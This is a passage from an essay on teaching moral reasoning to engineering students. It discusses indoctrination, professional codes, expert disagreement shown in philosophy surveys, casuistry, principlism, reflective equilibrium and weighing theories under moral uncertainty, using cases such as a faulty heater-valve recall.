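Hand answers that the best reasons for dealing with climate change concern ourselves and our children. He accepts that a standard benefiting only distant generations would need a different argument, and says teachers should treat it as an open question until someone provides one. This is consistent, but a teacher who relied only on Hand's argument could not tell students that an engineer choosing a site for nuclear waste would be wrong to let it poison people in 8,000 years. Most engineering teachers would want to say that. They can still use Hand's argument for a lesson about bribery, which hurts people now.

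Clayton and Stevens also ask why Hand should object to indoctrination at all. If the purpose of morality is to keep the peace, people who believe in it without thinking might keep the peace just as well. Hand replies that indoctrination harms people by damaging their ability to think, and that his standards prohibit causing harm. *In defence of rational moral education* adds that students may raise any objection to his argument. Indoctrination is also a practical problem for engineers, because someone indoctrinated into opposing bribery will not know how to judge a payment that goes by another name.

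### Habits before arguments

In *Moral Education within the social contract*, D'Olimpio objects that Hand leaves out the virtues, and emotions such as compassion, which are important in getting people to act morally. Hand replies that he wants adults to reason with children and also train them through instructions, rewards, punishments and their own example. Aristotle went further, holding that training has to come before reasoning.

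Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that anyone who is to learn from lectures on what is noble and just "must have been brought up in good habits". The lectures start from judgments that the listeners already make. A student who can see that it is shameful to hide a failed test has a starting point, and can learn the reason later. Aristotle considers young people poor students of the subject because they lack experience and follow their passions, and he says immature adults are no better. In Book 10 he compares the student's soul to soil that must be prepared before anything will grow. He says arguments can encourage young people who already love what is noble, but most people obey their passions and won't listen.

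If Aristotle is right, Cole's questions about the port official are useful only to students who already dislike cheating. But an engineering school can do some of the training itself. Davis (1999), in *Teaching Ethics Across the Engineering Curriculum*, describes a mathematics professor at the Illinois Institute of Technology who let students sign off on their calculus answers. A signed answer earned ten percent above full credit if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. Students who didn't sign had to explain what seemed wrong with their work, and could then get partial credit. The professor told them that people would one day depend on their calculations. After a semester of this, students might come to feel that admitting doubt is a normal part of the job.

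Training of this kind gives students a habit before they fully understand the reasons for it. This need not be indoctrination if teachers welcome arguments later, as Hare said of parents who teach a small child not to lie. A student who is used to looking for errors may even become more open to reasons. But people can also acquire bad habits this way, which is more worrying. Gert points out that Aristotle believed some people were natural slaves, and many of his well-brought-up listeners presumably found this obvious. A young engineer in an office where everyone signs drawings without reading them will soon find that normal too. Arguments must therefore be able to correct habits as well as build on them, and Aristotle doesn't seem very hopeful that they can.

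### The code of a profession

Davis is more optimistic about incoming students. By their teens they have learned not to lie, cheat or break promises, and they know the usual exceptions, so a university course has little to teach them about ordinary morality. They have not yet learned professional ethics, which Davis defines as the morally permissible standards that every member of a profession wants every other member to follow, even if that means having to follow them too. These standards apply to people only because they belong to the profession. Davis notes, for example, that architects, unlike nurses, have an obligation to advocate sustainable building.

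A code can bind engineers even though ordinary morality doesn't contain its rules. The public trusts engineers with important work because engineers generally do more than the law and the market require. Each engineer benefits from this trust, which depends on the others following the code. An engineer who enjoys the benefit but ignores the code takes unfair advantage of the rest, which is a form of cheating. Consequentialists, Kantians and virtue ethicists all have reasons to oppose cheating, so students can accept the argument without choosing between their theories.

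Some philosophers doubt that benefiting from a practice creates a duty to support it. Robert Nozick imagined neighbors who take turns entertaining the street over loudspeakers, and argued that a man who enjoys listening is not thereby obliged to give up a day to take his turn. Davis answers that engineers take part voluntarily. That answer is reasonable for someone who has chosen to practice as an engineer, but not yet for a first-year student in a required course.

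Teaching a shared code also helps answer the charge of indoctrination. A teacher can present the code as a fact about what engineers expect of one another, and students who dislike it can argue for changing it or choose other work. But Davis says that a real code can't require anything immoral, any more than counterfeit money can be money, so students must be able to judge what a code requires. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price, and argued that this protected public safety. The US Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978.

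### When the code doesn't settle the matter

A colleague of Davis's turned a thermodynamics exercise into an ethical problem about choosing a refrigerant for a new household refrigerator. R-12 does about 3 percent better than R-134a on power use and running costs, but it damages the ozone layer. The code requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", so protecting the ozone layer takes priority over the advertising department's interests. But a refrigerator that uses R-134a needs more electricity, and generating it causes pollution that also harms the public. The code gives no method for comparing the two harms.

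Davis suggests that the teacher mention the code and move on, or let the class discuss the problem and vote. Students learn from a vote what their classmates think, but not who is right. Davis also says that every code needs interpretation, and that experienced engineers are generally better at it than outsiders. That is plausible for questions about how reliable a compressor will be, but less so for how much pollution to accept in exchange for protecting the ozone layer, since engineers have no special authority on that. Governments eventually settled this choice by banning the production of R-12, but the ban doesn't settle later choices of the same kind.

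Clauses can also conflict. Engineering codes commonly tell engineers both to protect the public and to keep clients' information confidential. In Duchane's case, the word "paramount" settles the conflict, because the tenants are in immediate danger. But suppose the fault had a 1 in 50,000 chance of hurting anyone. Taken literally, "paramount" would still require Duchane to speak, and since every building carries some risk, engineers could hardly keep anything about a building confidential. Engineers therefore have to decide how much danger justifies breaking confidentiality. The second step of Gert's procedure would help, because Duchane could compare a world where everyone knows that engineers reveal even tiny risks with one where everyone knows they reveal only serious ones. Davis is right that students can learn a code and apply it to most cases without any moral theory, but they still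 need some way of reasoning about the rest.

### Arguing for one theory

A philosophy teacher might prefer the advocate approach, which means arguing for one ethical theory throughout the course and comparing its rivals with it. A Kantian lecturer, for example, would work out what Kant's theory implies about the heater valve and then explain why a utilitarian might disagree. Students get definite answers, which many of them want, and see how a philosopher defends a theory against objections. That should make them less likely to dismiss the theory as a caricature. The alternative is to show them the strengths and weaknesses of every theory without committing to any. This warns them against choosing too quickly but may leave them thinking that all the theories have failed.

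The charge of indoctrination is hardest to answer here, because the theory is controversial. By Hand's standard, the lecturer must not try to persuade the class that Kant was right. An advocate can reply that defending a view to students differs from trying to make them accept it. The lecturer could explain on the first day that many philosophers reject Kant, assign a utilitarian's best arguments in the utilitarian's own words, and promise top marks for a good essay against the lecturer's own view. But students have to believe that promise. Von Kriegstein's students often wrote as if they accepted theories they didn't believe, even in a course that advocated none of them, so having someone else grade the essays would help.

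## Whether disagreement among philosophers rules out a settled system

One lecturer may argue for Kant's ethics while a colleague argues just as well for utilitarianism. The philosopher Kirsten Meyer sees such disagreement as a serious obstacle to teaching correct moral principles. Balg (2023), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Education*, quotes Meyer asking whether teachers should advocate a Kantian position or a utilitarian one, or wait for philosophers to settle their centuries-old disputes, which Meyer doesn't expect to happen.

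Meyer would teach students skills such as debating instead. But a critic could turn the same worry against Cole's questions, Davis's tests and Gert's procedure:

1. Competent philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is correct.
2. Nobody can teach principles as settled while experts dispute them.
3. A method of moral reasoning needs settled principles.
4. So nobody can teach a method of moral reasoning as settled.

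The conclusion follows only if the principles that a method needs are the same ones that philosophers dispute.

### How much philosophers disagree

In late 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run the online philosophy index PhilPapers, invited 7,685 academic philosophers to answer questions about their views. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* include answers from 1,741 of them on normative ethics:

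| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Choose only this theory |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32% | 20% |
| Consequentialism | 31% | 21% |
| Virtue ethics | 37% | 25% |

The first column adds up to 100 percent only by coincidence, because people could accept several answers. A philosopher who accepted both deontology and virtue ethics is counted twice in that column and isn't counted in the second. The remaining 34 percent of respondents did not choose exactly one of the three theories. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) divides them into those who combined theories, usually two (about 15 percent of all respondents), and those who gave some other response (18 percent). Thirty-one people wrote in pluralism, the view that there are several basic moral principles, which was roughly Ross's position. Another 23 wrote in particularism, the view that good moral judgment does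 not depend on general principles.

No theory has a majority even on the more generous count, so a Kantian lecturer can't tell students that most philosophers share the lecturer's view. Specialists are no closer to agreement. Balg reports that 27 percent of those who work on normative ethics chose deontology, 20 percent consequentialism and 17 percent virtue ethics. Balg suggests that the disagreement has grown since a 2009 survey, when the figures were 35, 23 and 12 percent. That is doubtful, because the 2020 survey made it easier to accept several theories, and these figures probably exclude people who did.

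The results also call for caution because only 23 percent of the philosophers completed the survey, and most of those worked in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking universities. The labels are also crude. PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts* acknowledges that the answer options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. Someone can think that ethics starts from good character and also that promises create duties, so two people who chose different labels may not disagree much. But act and rule consequentialists share a label even though they disagree about whether the surgeon in Transplant should kill the healthy man.

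For teachers, the main limitation is that this question was about theories, so the answers don't show whether a deontologist and a consequentialist would advise Jay differently about inventing his figures.

### When an equal disagrees

*The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* uses a restaurant bill to support the conciliatory view, on which people should become less confident when they find that their peers disagree with them. A peer is someone who is as likely as you are to be right about the question. In the example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic split the bill in their heads, and one concludes that each person owes $35 while the other gets $40.

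On the conciliatory view, peers who are deeply divided should suspend belief. The article counts a split of 60/40 or closer as a deep division, or, when several theories compete, any split in which none has a clear majority. By this standard, philosophers should suspend belief about which ethical theory is correct. But if nineteen of twenty friends had got $35 and one had got $40, the one would probably have made a mistake, and the others could keep their answer.

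On the steadfast view, people can often keep their beliefs even when a peer disagrees. If one friend did the sum correctly, the other's mistake doesn't make it any less correct. This view seems stubborn in the restaurant example, but the conciliatory view has problems too. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* lists three: people's beliefs start to follow other people's opinions, people lose most of their beliefs about anything controversial, and supporters of the view apparently have to give it up when they meet a steadfast peer. In the PhilPapers Survey, 70 percent of those who answered thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. This slightly supports the steadfast view, although someone could accept that rational disagreement is possible and still think that both people should become less confident after comparing their views.

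Sarah McGrath applied conciliatory reasoning to morality in 2008. She calls a belief controversial if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are wrong than that you are. If two people remember a train timetable differently and neither has the better memory, neither knows when the train leaves, even if one happens to be right. McGrath argues that controversial moral beliefs are not knowledge either.

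King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, replies that the argument's key premise has too little support and is probably false. Finding people who disagree with you about the death penalty is easier than finding one who has all your evidence and judges it equally well. Sherman, in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, reads McGrath as claiming that nobody can treat their own moral judgment as more credible than anyone else's. Sherman argues that people who favor gender equality or marriage equality already have grounds to reject this. A man who has discussed women's careers only with other men, for example, has missed a lot of the evidence.

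These replies are less useful to a philosopher defending an ethical theory. Balg points out that professional philosophers have similar qualifications and know the same arguments, so a Kantian can't easily dismiss a utilitarian colleague as ill informed.

The second step of the critic's argument is therefore about right for ethical theories, and it doesn't depend on the conciliatory view. A steadfast Kantian may be entitled to keep believing Kant, but whether a question is settled depends on the state of the debate, and a Kantian can see that the debate is still open. Telling first-year students that it is closed would be misleading.

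The same reasoning doesn't apply to principles that hardly anyone disputes. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* notes that a professional mathematician is no more likely than the rest of us to get 4 × 12 right. Similarly, an ethicist is probably no better than an engineer at seeing that Matz should not have paid Agnew.

### Other subjects with disputed foundations

Teachers of other subjects manage without agreed foundations. Engineering students learn calculus, for example, although philosophers disagree about the foundations of mathematics. In the PhilPapers Survey, the most popular position on those foundations, structuralism (roughly, the view that mathematics is about patterns), got only 21 percent.

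Physicists disagree in a similar way about how to interpret quantum mechanics. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* describes a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 1,100 researchers. The largest group, 36 percent, favored the Copenhagen interpretation, on which a particle has no definite position until somebody measures it. Another 15 percent favored the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome happens in some universe. Only 24 percent thought their favorite interpretation was correct, while the others considered it merely adequate or useful. Yet physicists all do the same calculations, and engineers use those calculations to design computer chips.

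This gives ethics teachers only limited reassurance. The interpretations of quantum mechanics broadly predict the same results, so a chip designer never has to choose between them, just as Lawlor's physicist can study motion without first finding a theory of everything. Ethical theories, however, sometimes give different results. For example, act consequentialism seems to require the killing in Transplant, while Kant's theory forbids it.

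Statistics is a closer match. Frequentists think of a probability as how often something happens in the long run, and Bayesians as a degree of belief, updated as evidence comes in. Suppose an engineer tests 10 gas valves and none of them sticks. A frequentist can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 26 percent of such valves stick. A Bayesian who treats past experience with similar valves as worth another 100 successful tests would put the limit below 3 percent. After 10,000 successful tests, both would put it at about 0.03 percent.

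Statisticians have argued for generations about Bayesian and frequentist methods, but lecturers still teach engineers both. They can tell students that the two nearly always agree when there is plenty of data, and warn them to be careful with small samples. An ethics lecturer could similarly teach students which kinds of case the ethical theories agree about, and warn them about the others.

### A commission that agreed about cases

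Applied ethicists seem to manage without an agreed theory, which suggests that a method of moral reasoning doesn't need one. In *why ambitious ethical theories don’t serve applied ethics*, Levine draws on 15 years at an applied ethics center and reports that most applied ethicists doubt that such theories can resolve significant practical problems. They may ask students what Kant would say about blockchain, but they rarely write papers like that. One of Levine's explanations is that applying a single theory neglects the others, while applying several often leads to a dilemma. Levine admits that the evidence is anecdotal.

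Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin gave a more detailed example in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In 1974 Congress set up a national commission on research with human subjects. Two years earlier, newspapers had revealed that government doctors had for decades left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis so they could study the disease. The commission had to recommend rules for research on groups such as children and prisoners. Jonsen was one of its 11 members, and Toulmin, a philosopher, was a consultant to it.

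The members included scientists, lawyers and theologians, with different religious beliefs or none. According to Jonsen and Toulmin, the members mostly agreed about what researchers may do in particular kinds of case, and began to disagree when they explained why. They started from clear cases and asked how the harder ones differed. It is clearly acceptable to try a promising treatment on a dying child when everything else has failed, and clearly wrong to give a healthy child a dangerous drug out of curiosity. Taking a little blood from a healthy child for research falls in between. People can discuss how much risk it involves, and what the parents and the child think, without first deciding whether Kant or Mill was right.

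Jonsen and Toulmin call this kind of reasoning casuistry and, unlike Haws, mean it as praise. However, one member of the commission, the law professor David Louisell, dissented from part of its report on research on fetuses, where disagreements about abortion were hard to avoid. The commission also went on to publish three general principles in its Belmont Report: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. These are more like Ross's duties than like a complete theory. So the commission's work is good evidence that people can reason together without a shared theory, but not that they can do without shared principles.

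People can also agree about a case and be wrong. In 1969, a panel of doctors reviewed the Tuskegee study, and nearly all of them thought it should continue. They might have done better if they had compared the men in the study with their own patients and asked what justified treating them differently.

### What philosophers agree about in practice

The PhilPapers Survey also asked about some practical questions:

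| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester | 82% permissible, 13% impermissible |
| Capital punishment | 75% impermissible, 18% permissible |
| Human genetic engineering | 64% permissible, 19% impermissible |
| Eating animals and animal products | 48% accept both, 26% accept only products such as milk, 18% accept neither |

No theory had the support of more than 37 percent of philosophers, so a majority of 82 percent must include many people who reject one another's theories. Philosophers are much more divided about eating animals, so agreement on one practical question does not guarantee agreement on another.

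Surveys like this probably understate how much philosophers agree, because there is little point in asking a question that everyone would answer the same way, such as whether an engineer may fake a safety test. Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024), in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, asked a question closer to that kind. Of the 200 researchers who answered their survey, 95 percent agreed that patients should be allowed to refuse treatment that would benefit them. The same researchers were split on whether scientists may use great apes in medical research, with 33 percent in favor and 52 percent against.

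Balg thinks teachers may be able to pass on experts' knowledge when the experts agree. On this view, Hand cites the wrong kind of agreement when he appeals to a broad consensus in society, since physics teachers rely on physicists and not on the public. Balg points out that 86 percent of specialists in applied ethics consider abortion permissible, but adds that the evidence is still limited and that it is hard to say how large a majority has to be.

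The value of a majority also depends on how its members reached their views. If 101 people are each right 60 percent of the time and judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If they all copy one teacher, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time.

Philosophers may share a background that affects their answers, even though they don't simply copy each other. Räsänen and colleagues found that 60.5 percent of theists disagreed that abortion is permissible, compared with only 10 percent of atheists. In the PhilPapers Survey, 67 percent of respondents were atheists or leaned that way. The large majority who consider abortion permissible therefore probably reflects, in part, who becomes a philosopher, and is a poor reason to tell a religious student that the question is settled. The agreement about refusing treatment is better evidence, because a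 majority of 95 percent must include most believers too.

Teaching students to reason for themselves doesn't avoid the problem of expert disagreement. Balg argues that if this disagreement prevents a lecturer from knowing whether eating meat is wrong, it also prevents a student who works through the arguments from knowing. The student will probably also disagree with classmates who have had the same lessons. Balg concludes that disagreement is a bigger problem for teaching moral reasoning than for teaching moral knowledge, because students who make up their own minds may disagree even when the experts don't.

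This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Cole's students can discover what philosophers couldn't. But Cole doesn't need to promise them knowledge about every question. A student may finish the course still unsure about eating meat but able to see that "animals eat each other" is a bad argument for it, since animals do plenty of things that nobody thinks people should copy. Students can learn this without knowing which view is correct, although they will also need a way to decide what to do while they are unsure.

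### Theories that agree on purpose

Davis teaches his students that moral theories are supposed to be "extensionally equivalent", meaning that they give the same verdicts, at least in clear cases like that of Matz and Agnew. This takes constant revision, which he compares to an arms race because other philosophers respond to each revision by looking for a new case that the revised theory can't handle.

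When a theory conflicts with their judgment about a case, philosophers revise the theory because they are more confident about the case. This would make little sense if they had to settle on a theory before they could be confident about any case, which is a strong reason to reject the third step of the critic's argument.

However, fewer cases are clear than one might expect. In a case related to Transplant, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. In the PhilPapers Survey, 56 percent of philosophers said not to push him, 22 percent said to push him, and the rest gave other answers. Philosophers who would push him presumably feel little pressure to revise their theories. The arms race can also preserve mistakes. If every philosopher in Aristotle's time had revised their theories to fit what respectable people were sure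 of, all the theories would have permitted slavery.

### Parfit's mountain

Derek Parfit thought that the theories agreed about more than the clear cases. In *On What Matters* (2011), he tried to show that Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists had been climbing the same mountain on different sides. The contractualist he had in mind was T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The main argument goes roughly like this:

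1. Parfit starts with a revised version of Kant's universal-law formula: people should follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
2. Some principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them, which gives each person an impartial reason to choose them.
3. Some people would be worse off under these principles, so they also have personal reasons to choose others. Parfit argues that these reasons are never strong enough to make it irrational to choose the best principles.
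4. Any very different principles would make things go worse, and the people who lost most by them would not have enough reason to choose them.
5. The best principles are therefore the only ones that everyone could rationally choose, and Kantians and rule consequentialists should accept the same principles.

Parfit then argued that nobody could reasonably reject these principles, so Scanlon should accept them too.

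The third step is demanding for people who would lose everything. Suppose the best principles allow someone to save five strangers instead of you. Parfit thinks you could rationally choose those principles, because it can be rational to give up your life for several other people, even if refusing would also be rational. Anyone who thinks people have a decisive reason to protect their own lives will reject the argument at this step.

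Some of the philosophers Parfit wanted to unite were not convinced either. Kantians such as Allen Wood and Barbara Herman replied that his revisions left out much of what matters in Kant. Scanlon worried about adding up different people's small losses. Suppose a recall would save one heater owner's life and cost four million shareholders $10 each. Scanlon would compare the owner's loss with that of a single shareholder, which would clearly favor the recall. Parfit wanted him to let people's losses be added together, in which case the shareholders' combined loss of $40 million might matter.

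Parfit's convergence also leaves out many philosophers. Act consequentialists don't accept that rules determine what is right, and virtue ethicists start from different premises. Susan Wolf, in a reply that Parfit published in the same work, doubted that morality needed a single unifying principle. In her view, each tradition may contain an important insight, and these insights can conflict.

If Parfit's convergence thesis is right, philosophers disagree less than the survey suggests. But philosophers dispute the thesis too, so a teacher can't present it as settled. Even a teacher who accepts it would have to work out which principles are best, and that depends partly on facts about how people behave, which philosophers can't discover by reasoning alone.

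### Several reasonable answers

If Wolf is right, some moral questions may have more than one reasonable answer, and students can easily hear that as permission to give any answer they like. Callcut (2006), in *The Value of Teaching Moral Skepticism*, reports a reply that Wolf heard from Gert. When Gert teaches ethics, he compares asking what the best policy on euthanasia is with asking who the best hitter in baseball is. Fans may have several plausible candidates, since one player hits more home runs and another gets on base more often, but the statistics show why most players are not plausible candidates. Wolf thinks that people who expect every objective question to have exactly one reasonable answer confuse "objectivity with uniqueness".

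Callcut compares moral knowledge to knowledge about basketball. Students are sure that Michael Jordan is a better player than Callcut, even if they can't explain how they know. Callcut suggests that they can also know it is wrong to torture children without having a theory of moral knowledge.

An obvious objection to the comparison with baseball is that people agree less about how to measure ethical matters than about how to measure hitting. Baseball fans agree about what counts as a home run, but the students who applied Davis's harm test to the gas heaters couldn't agree about what counted as a harm. The comparison doesn't need that much agreement, though, because a player who is worse than another on every statistic can't be the best hitter, whichever statistic matters most.

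Students can use this reasoning to reject keeping quiet about the valve. As long as the owners don't mind the inconvenience too much, sending the letter is better than keeping quiet, even on the manager's own cost-benefit calculation. The letter also tells the owners the truth, which matters to a Kantian, and an honest engineer would prefer to send it. The class can therefore rule out silence without choosing a theory. They can't choose between the letter and a recall in the same way, because a recall would save more lives but cost much more.

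Eating meat is a harder case because people also disagree about which answers are reasonable. A baseball fan who prefers one hitter can admit that another is a good choice. Many vegetarians, however, think that eating meat is seriously wrong, not one of several acceptable policies. A teacher who tells the class that either choice is acceptable is disagreeing with those vegetarians.

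## What to do when ethical theories give opposite verdicts

A set of ethical theories is a method only if it includes a procedure for cases where the theories conflict. Silence about the heater valve was easy to reject because the letter was better on every theory. But suppose the company can only keep quiet or recall the heaters. The simple cost-benefit analysis now favors silence, while a deontologist favors the recall because it is the only way to tell the owners.

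### Sticking with one theory

The simplest solution is to follow one theory and ignore the others. Levine suggests that people may choose among the respectable theories simply by intuition or preference. A more principled rule, which philosophers call My Favorite Theory, is to follow whichever theory one thinks is most likely to be correct.

One problem with the rule is that its verdict can depend on how theories are divided. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, imagine that Sophie could kill one person to save ten. She is 60 percent confident in utilitarianism and 40 percent confident in a theory that forbids the killing, so under the rule she should kill. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, both of which favor the killing, and finds them equally likely. Each version now has only 30 percent of her confidence, so the theory that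 forbids the killing becomes her favorite, and under the rule she should not kill.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule that people should follow the moral theory they are most confident in. They proposed treating two views as the same theory only if they will never disagree about what to do. But then someone could be 2 percent confident in utilitarianism and 1 percent confident in each of 98 slightly different theories that give extra weight to helping the worst off. This person would have to follow utilitarianism despite being 98 percent sure that it is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Gustafsson gave up the rule in 2022 because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative on every theory the person takes seriously.

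Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids the problem of counting theories, but it still ignores how much is at stake. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 51 percent chance that a recall would be a slightly wrong use of money, and a 49 percent chance that silence would be terribly wrong. Under this rule, the engineer should keep quiet, which seems reckless.

### Weighing principles case by case

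Ross would have the engineer weigh duties instead of choosing a theory. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made a similar approach standard in medical ethics with their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. They use four principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. Critics named the approach principlism.

*The independence of medical ethics* describes medical ethics as a mid-level theory, compatible with several more general ones. A Kantian and a utilitarian can both accept, for different reasons, that doctors should respect patients' choices. The general theories then play little part in the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* reports that most philosophically inclined writers on bioethics avoid high-level theory.

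In the valve case, nonmaleficence favors the recall, and so does autonomy, since owners can't decide what to do about a fault they don't know about. Beneficence might favor spending the $40 million on something that saves more lives. Justice raises the question of who should pay for the company's mistake. The principles are unranked, so the engineer still has to decide which matters most.

K. Danner Clouser and Gert considered this a fatal weakness. Dale (2023), in *A Critique of Principlism*, quotes their complaint that such principles are at best "checklists naming issues worth remembering". Dale agrees, comparing the principles to a flashlight that lets people see the moral features of a case but gives them no way to decide between those features.

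Beauchamp acknowledges that letting one obligation override another strikes some people as "precariously flexible". He answers that principles also conflict in law, where nobody can avoid using judgment, and that people can often satisfy part of each obligation. Beauchamp and Childress limit the flexibility by setting conditions for overriding a principle, including that there is no morally better alternative and that the person infringes the principle as little as possible. These conditions rule out silence whenever the company could write to the owners, although they don't settle whether it owes them a recall. The principles therefore give more guidance than a checklist, but less than Clouser and Gert wanted.

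Annoni (2026) thinks the two sides have incommensurable starting points. Clouser and Gert derive norms from a systematic moral theory, while Beauchamp and Childress draw their principles from existing clinical guidelines. Annoni accepts that the lack of a theoretical foundation limits principlism.

Gert's system doesn't settle every conflict either, because people rank harms differently. He points out that even people who think pain is the only harm have no agreed way to compare intense pain for a few with milder pain for many. He doesn't consider this a defect. In his experience on a hospital ethics committee, discussions went better when everyone accepted that a controversial problem had more than one acceptable solution, because the person in charge could then choose one without treating the others as immoral. His two-step procedure gives people a definite question to ask about breaking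 a rule, but in the hardest cases they have to use judgment to answer it, as Beauchamp says.

### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

People who weigh principles one case at a time may decide similar cases differently without noticing. Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is meant to prevent this. The course handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) sets out a narrow version as a recipe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains the wider version that Rawls preferred. Together they give roughly these steps:

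1. Start with your moral judgments, both about particular cases and about general matters.
2. Keep those that you hold with confidence and made when you were well informed, calm and had nothing to gain.
3. Propose principles that would explain these judgments.
4. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, revise one or the other.
5. Consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant knowledge from subjects such as psychology. Continue until everything fits together.

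The narrow version allows only small changes to the initial judgments and leaves out the fifth step.

Suppose the engineer is sure that the company should tell owners about the valve, and equally sure that it needn't tell them that a hot heater can burn their hands. The principle "disclose every danger" fits the first judgment but not the second, so the engineer changes it to "disclose dangers that the people at risk don't expect and would want to know about". This fits both judgments, but it also applies to tenants, and the engineer had assumed that the company only needed to contact buyers. Finding no good reason to treat tenants differently, the engineer keeps the principle and gives up that assumption.

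Critics object that this may only make people's prejudices consistent. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think people's initial beliefs are credible. If they aren't, making them consistent won't help. An engineer who has only worked where everyone hides faults could develop a consistent set of principles that allows hiding them. Hare made a similar objection. Singer thinks people refuse to push the man off the footbridge because humans evolved strong emotional reactions to close-up violence, and that these reactions don't show that pushing him is worse than diverting the trolley. In a 2015 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that even professional philosophers' judgments depended on the order in which they read the cases.

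Supporters of the wide version can accept these findings and use them in step 5. Someone who learns that the order of the cases matters can go through them again in a different order. Step 2 also removes some prejudices, such as slave owners' views about slavery, since the owners stood to gain from it. But because step 2 requires confidence, it can also strengthen prejudice. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person with far-right views who feels only a faint attraction to equality. Step 2 could remove that faint judgment and leave the confident prejudices in place. A teacher can fix this by letting students keep judgments they are unsure about.

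Singer also calls the wide version "close to vacuous", because its defenders can treat almost any criticism as one more thing to consider. Scanlon partly agrees, but points out that the method does rule out deciding in advance that one kind of judgment is beyond question or that another kind doesn't count. That is a sensible rule for a discussion, but the engineer can't use it to decide what to do by Friday. In its pure form, the method also requires people to consider every plausible principle and all the arguments for it, which nobody can do.

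*Putting Public Health Ethics into Practice* bases a framework for public health on reflective equilibrium, partly because an analysis based on a single theory depends so much on which theory is chosen. But two people who carefully follow Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium can also end up with different principles. Scanlon suggests that they retrace their reasoning to find where they diverged. This would work well in a class. Two students who disagree about the recall might discover that they had judged the tenants' case differently, and they could then discuss that case.

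### Weighting theories by confidence

People who are unsure of the facts often weigh each possible outcome by its probability. MacAskill and colleagues would treat uncertainty about morality the same way. A person estimates how likely each theory is to be correct, then scores each option under each theory by how strong the reasons for it are according to that theory. The person multiplies each score by the probability of the theory, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

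MacAskill and colleagues argue that we can assign probabilities to moral theories, even though each theory is either correct or not. They give the example of a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth decimal digit of pi is a 7. The digit isn't a matter of chance, but someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for the bet. They also describe a person who doesn't know whether chickens count as persons, and who can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

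Their method can also recommend a compromise that no theory supports. In one example, a doctor named Susan can give a medicine to a human patient, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it between them. She thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. If she gives all the medicine to either patient, she has a 50 percent chance of doing something extremely wrong. Splitting it is slightly wrong on both views, but it seems the best choice because it avoids that risk.

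Suppose the engineer in the valve case has a confidence of 0.6 in consequentialism and 0.4 in deontology. The consequentialist scores come from the earlier calculation, in millions of dollars. The deontological scores are invented, with 0 for the recall, which wrongs nobody, and −10 for keeping the owners uninformed.

| Option | Consequentialism | Deontology | Weighted total | Total with deontology's scores tripled |
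|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | −10 | −4 | −12 |
| Recall | −14 | 0 | −8.4 | −8.4 |

Silence ranks higher on the original scores, but the recall ranks higher if the engineer multiplies deontology's scores by 3, or by any number above 2.1. The multiplier changes the exchange rate between the two scales while the engineer's confidence in each theory stays the same. In money, a score of −10 treats the wrong done to the owners as equivalent to $10 million of harm, or $100 per owner. The recall ranks higher if the engineer values the wrong to each owner at more than $210.

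Neither theory supplies that figure. The cost-benefit analysis put no separate number on deception, and a Kantian would refuse to give one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kant's theory classifies acts as satisfying or violating the categorical imperative. It doesn't imply that murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

Philosophers have suggested several ways to find an exchange rate. One is to look for something that has the same value in both theories. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count can use the value of a human life as a common unit, but a common unit is harder to find for a utilitarian and a Kantian. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every theory. In the valve case, this means multiplying deontology's scores by 1.4, and silence then scores better, at −5.6 against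 −8.4. But when two theories disagree about only two options, Lockhart's rule always favors the theory that the person finds more likely, so it gives the same answer as My Favorite Theory. A third proposal is to equalize how widely each theory's scores vary across all possible options, but there are infinitely many options and no obvious way to decide how much each should count.

MacAskill and colleagues sometimes get a rough rate from judgments about cases. One case is Singer's argument that refusing to give to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that saving a life through charity costs about $3,200, and think it would be wrong to refuse to spend that much for even a 1 in 10 chance of saving the drowning child. If so, refusing to give if Singer is right is at least ten times as serious a mistake as giving if he is wrong, and 10 percent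 confidence in his view is enough to favor giving. They are much less sure about a 1 in 100 chance. The engineer could similarly consider how much a company ought to spend to avoid deceiving 100,000 people. But the answer would be another moral judgment, of the kind that Ross expected people to make without arithmetic.

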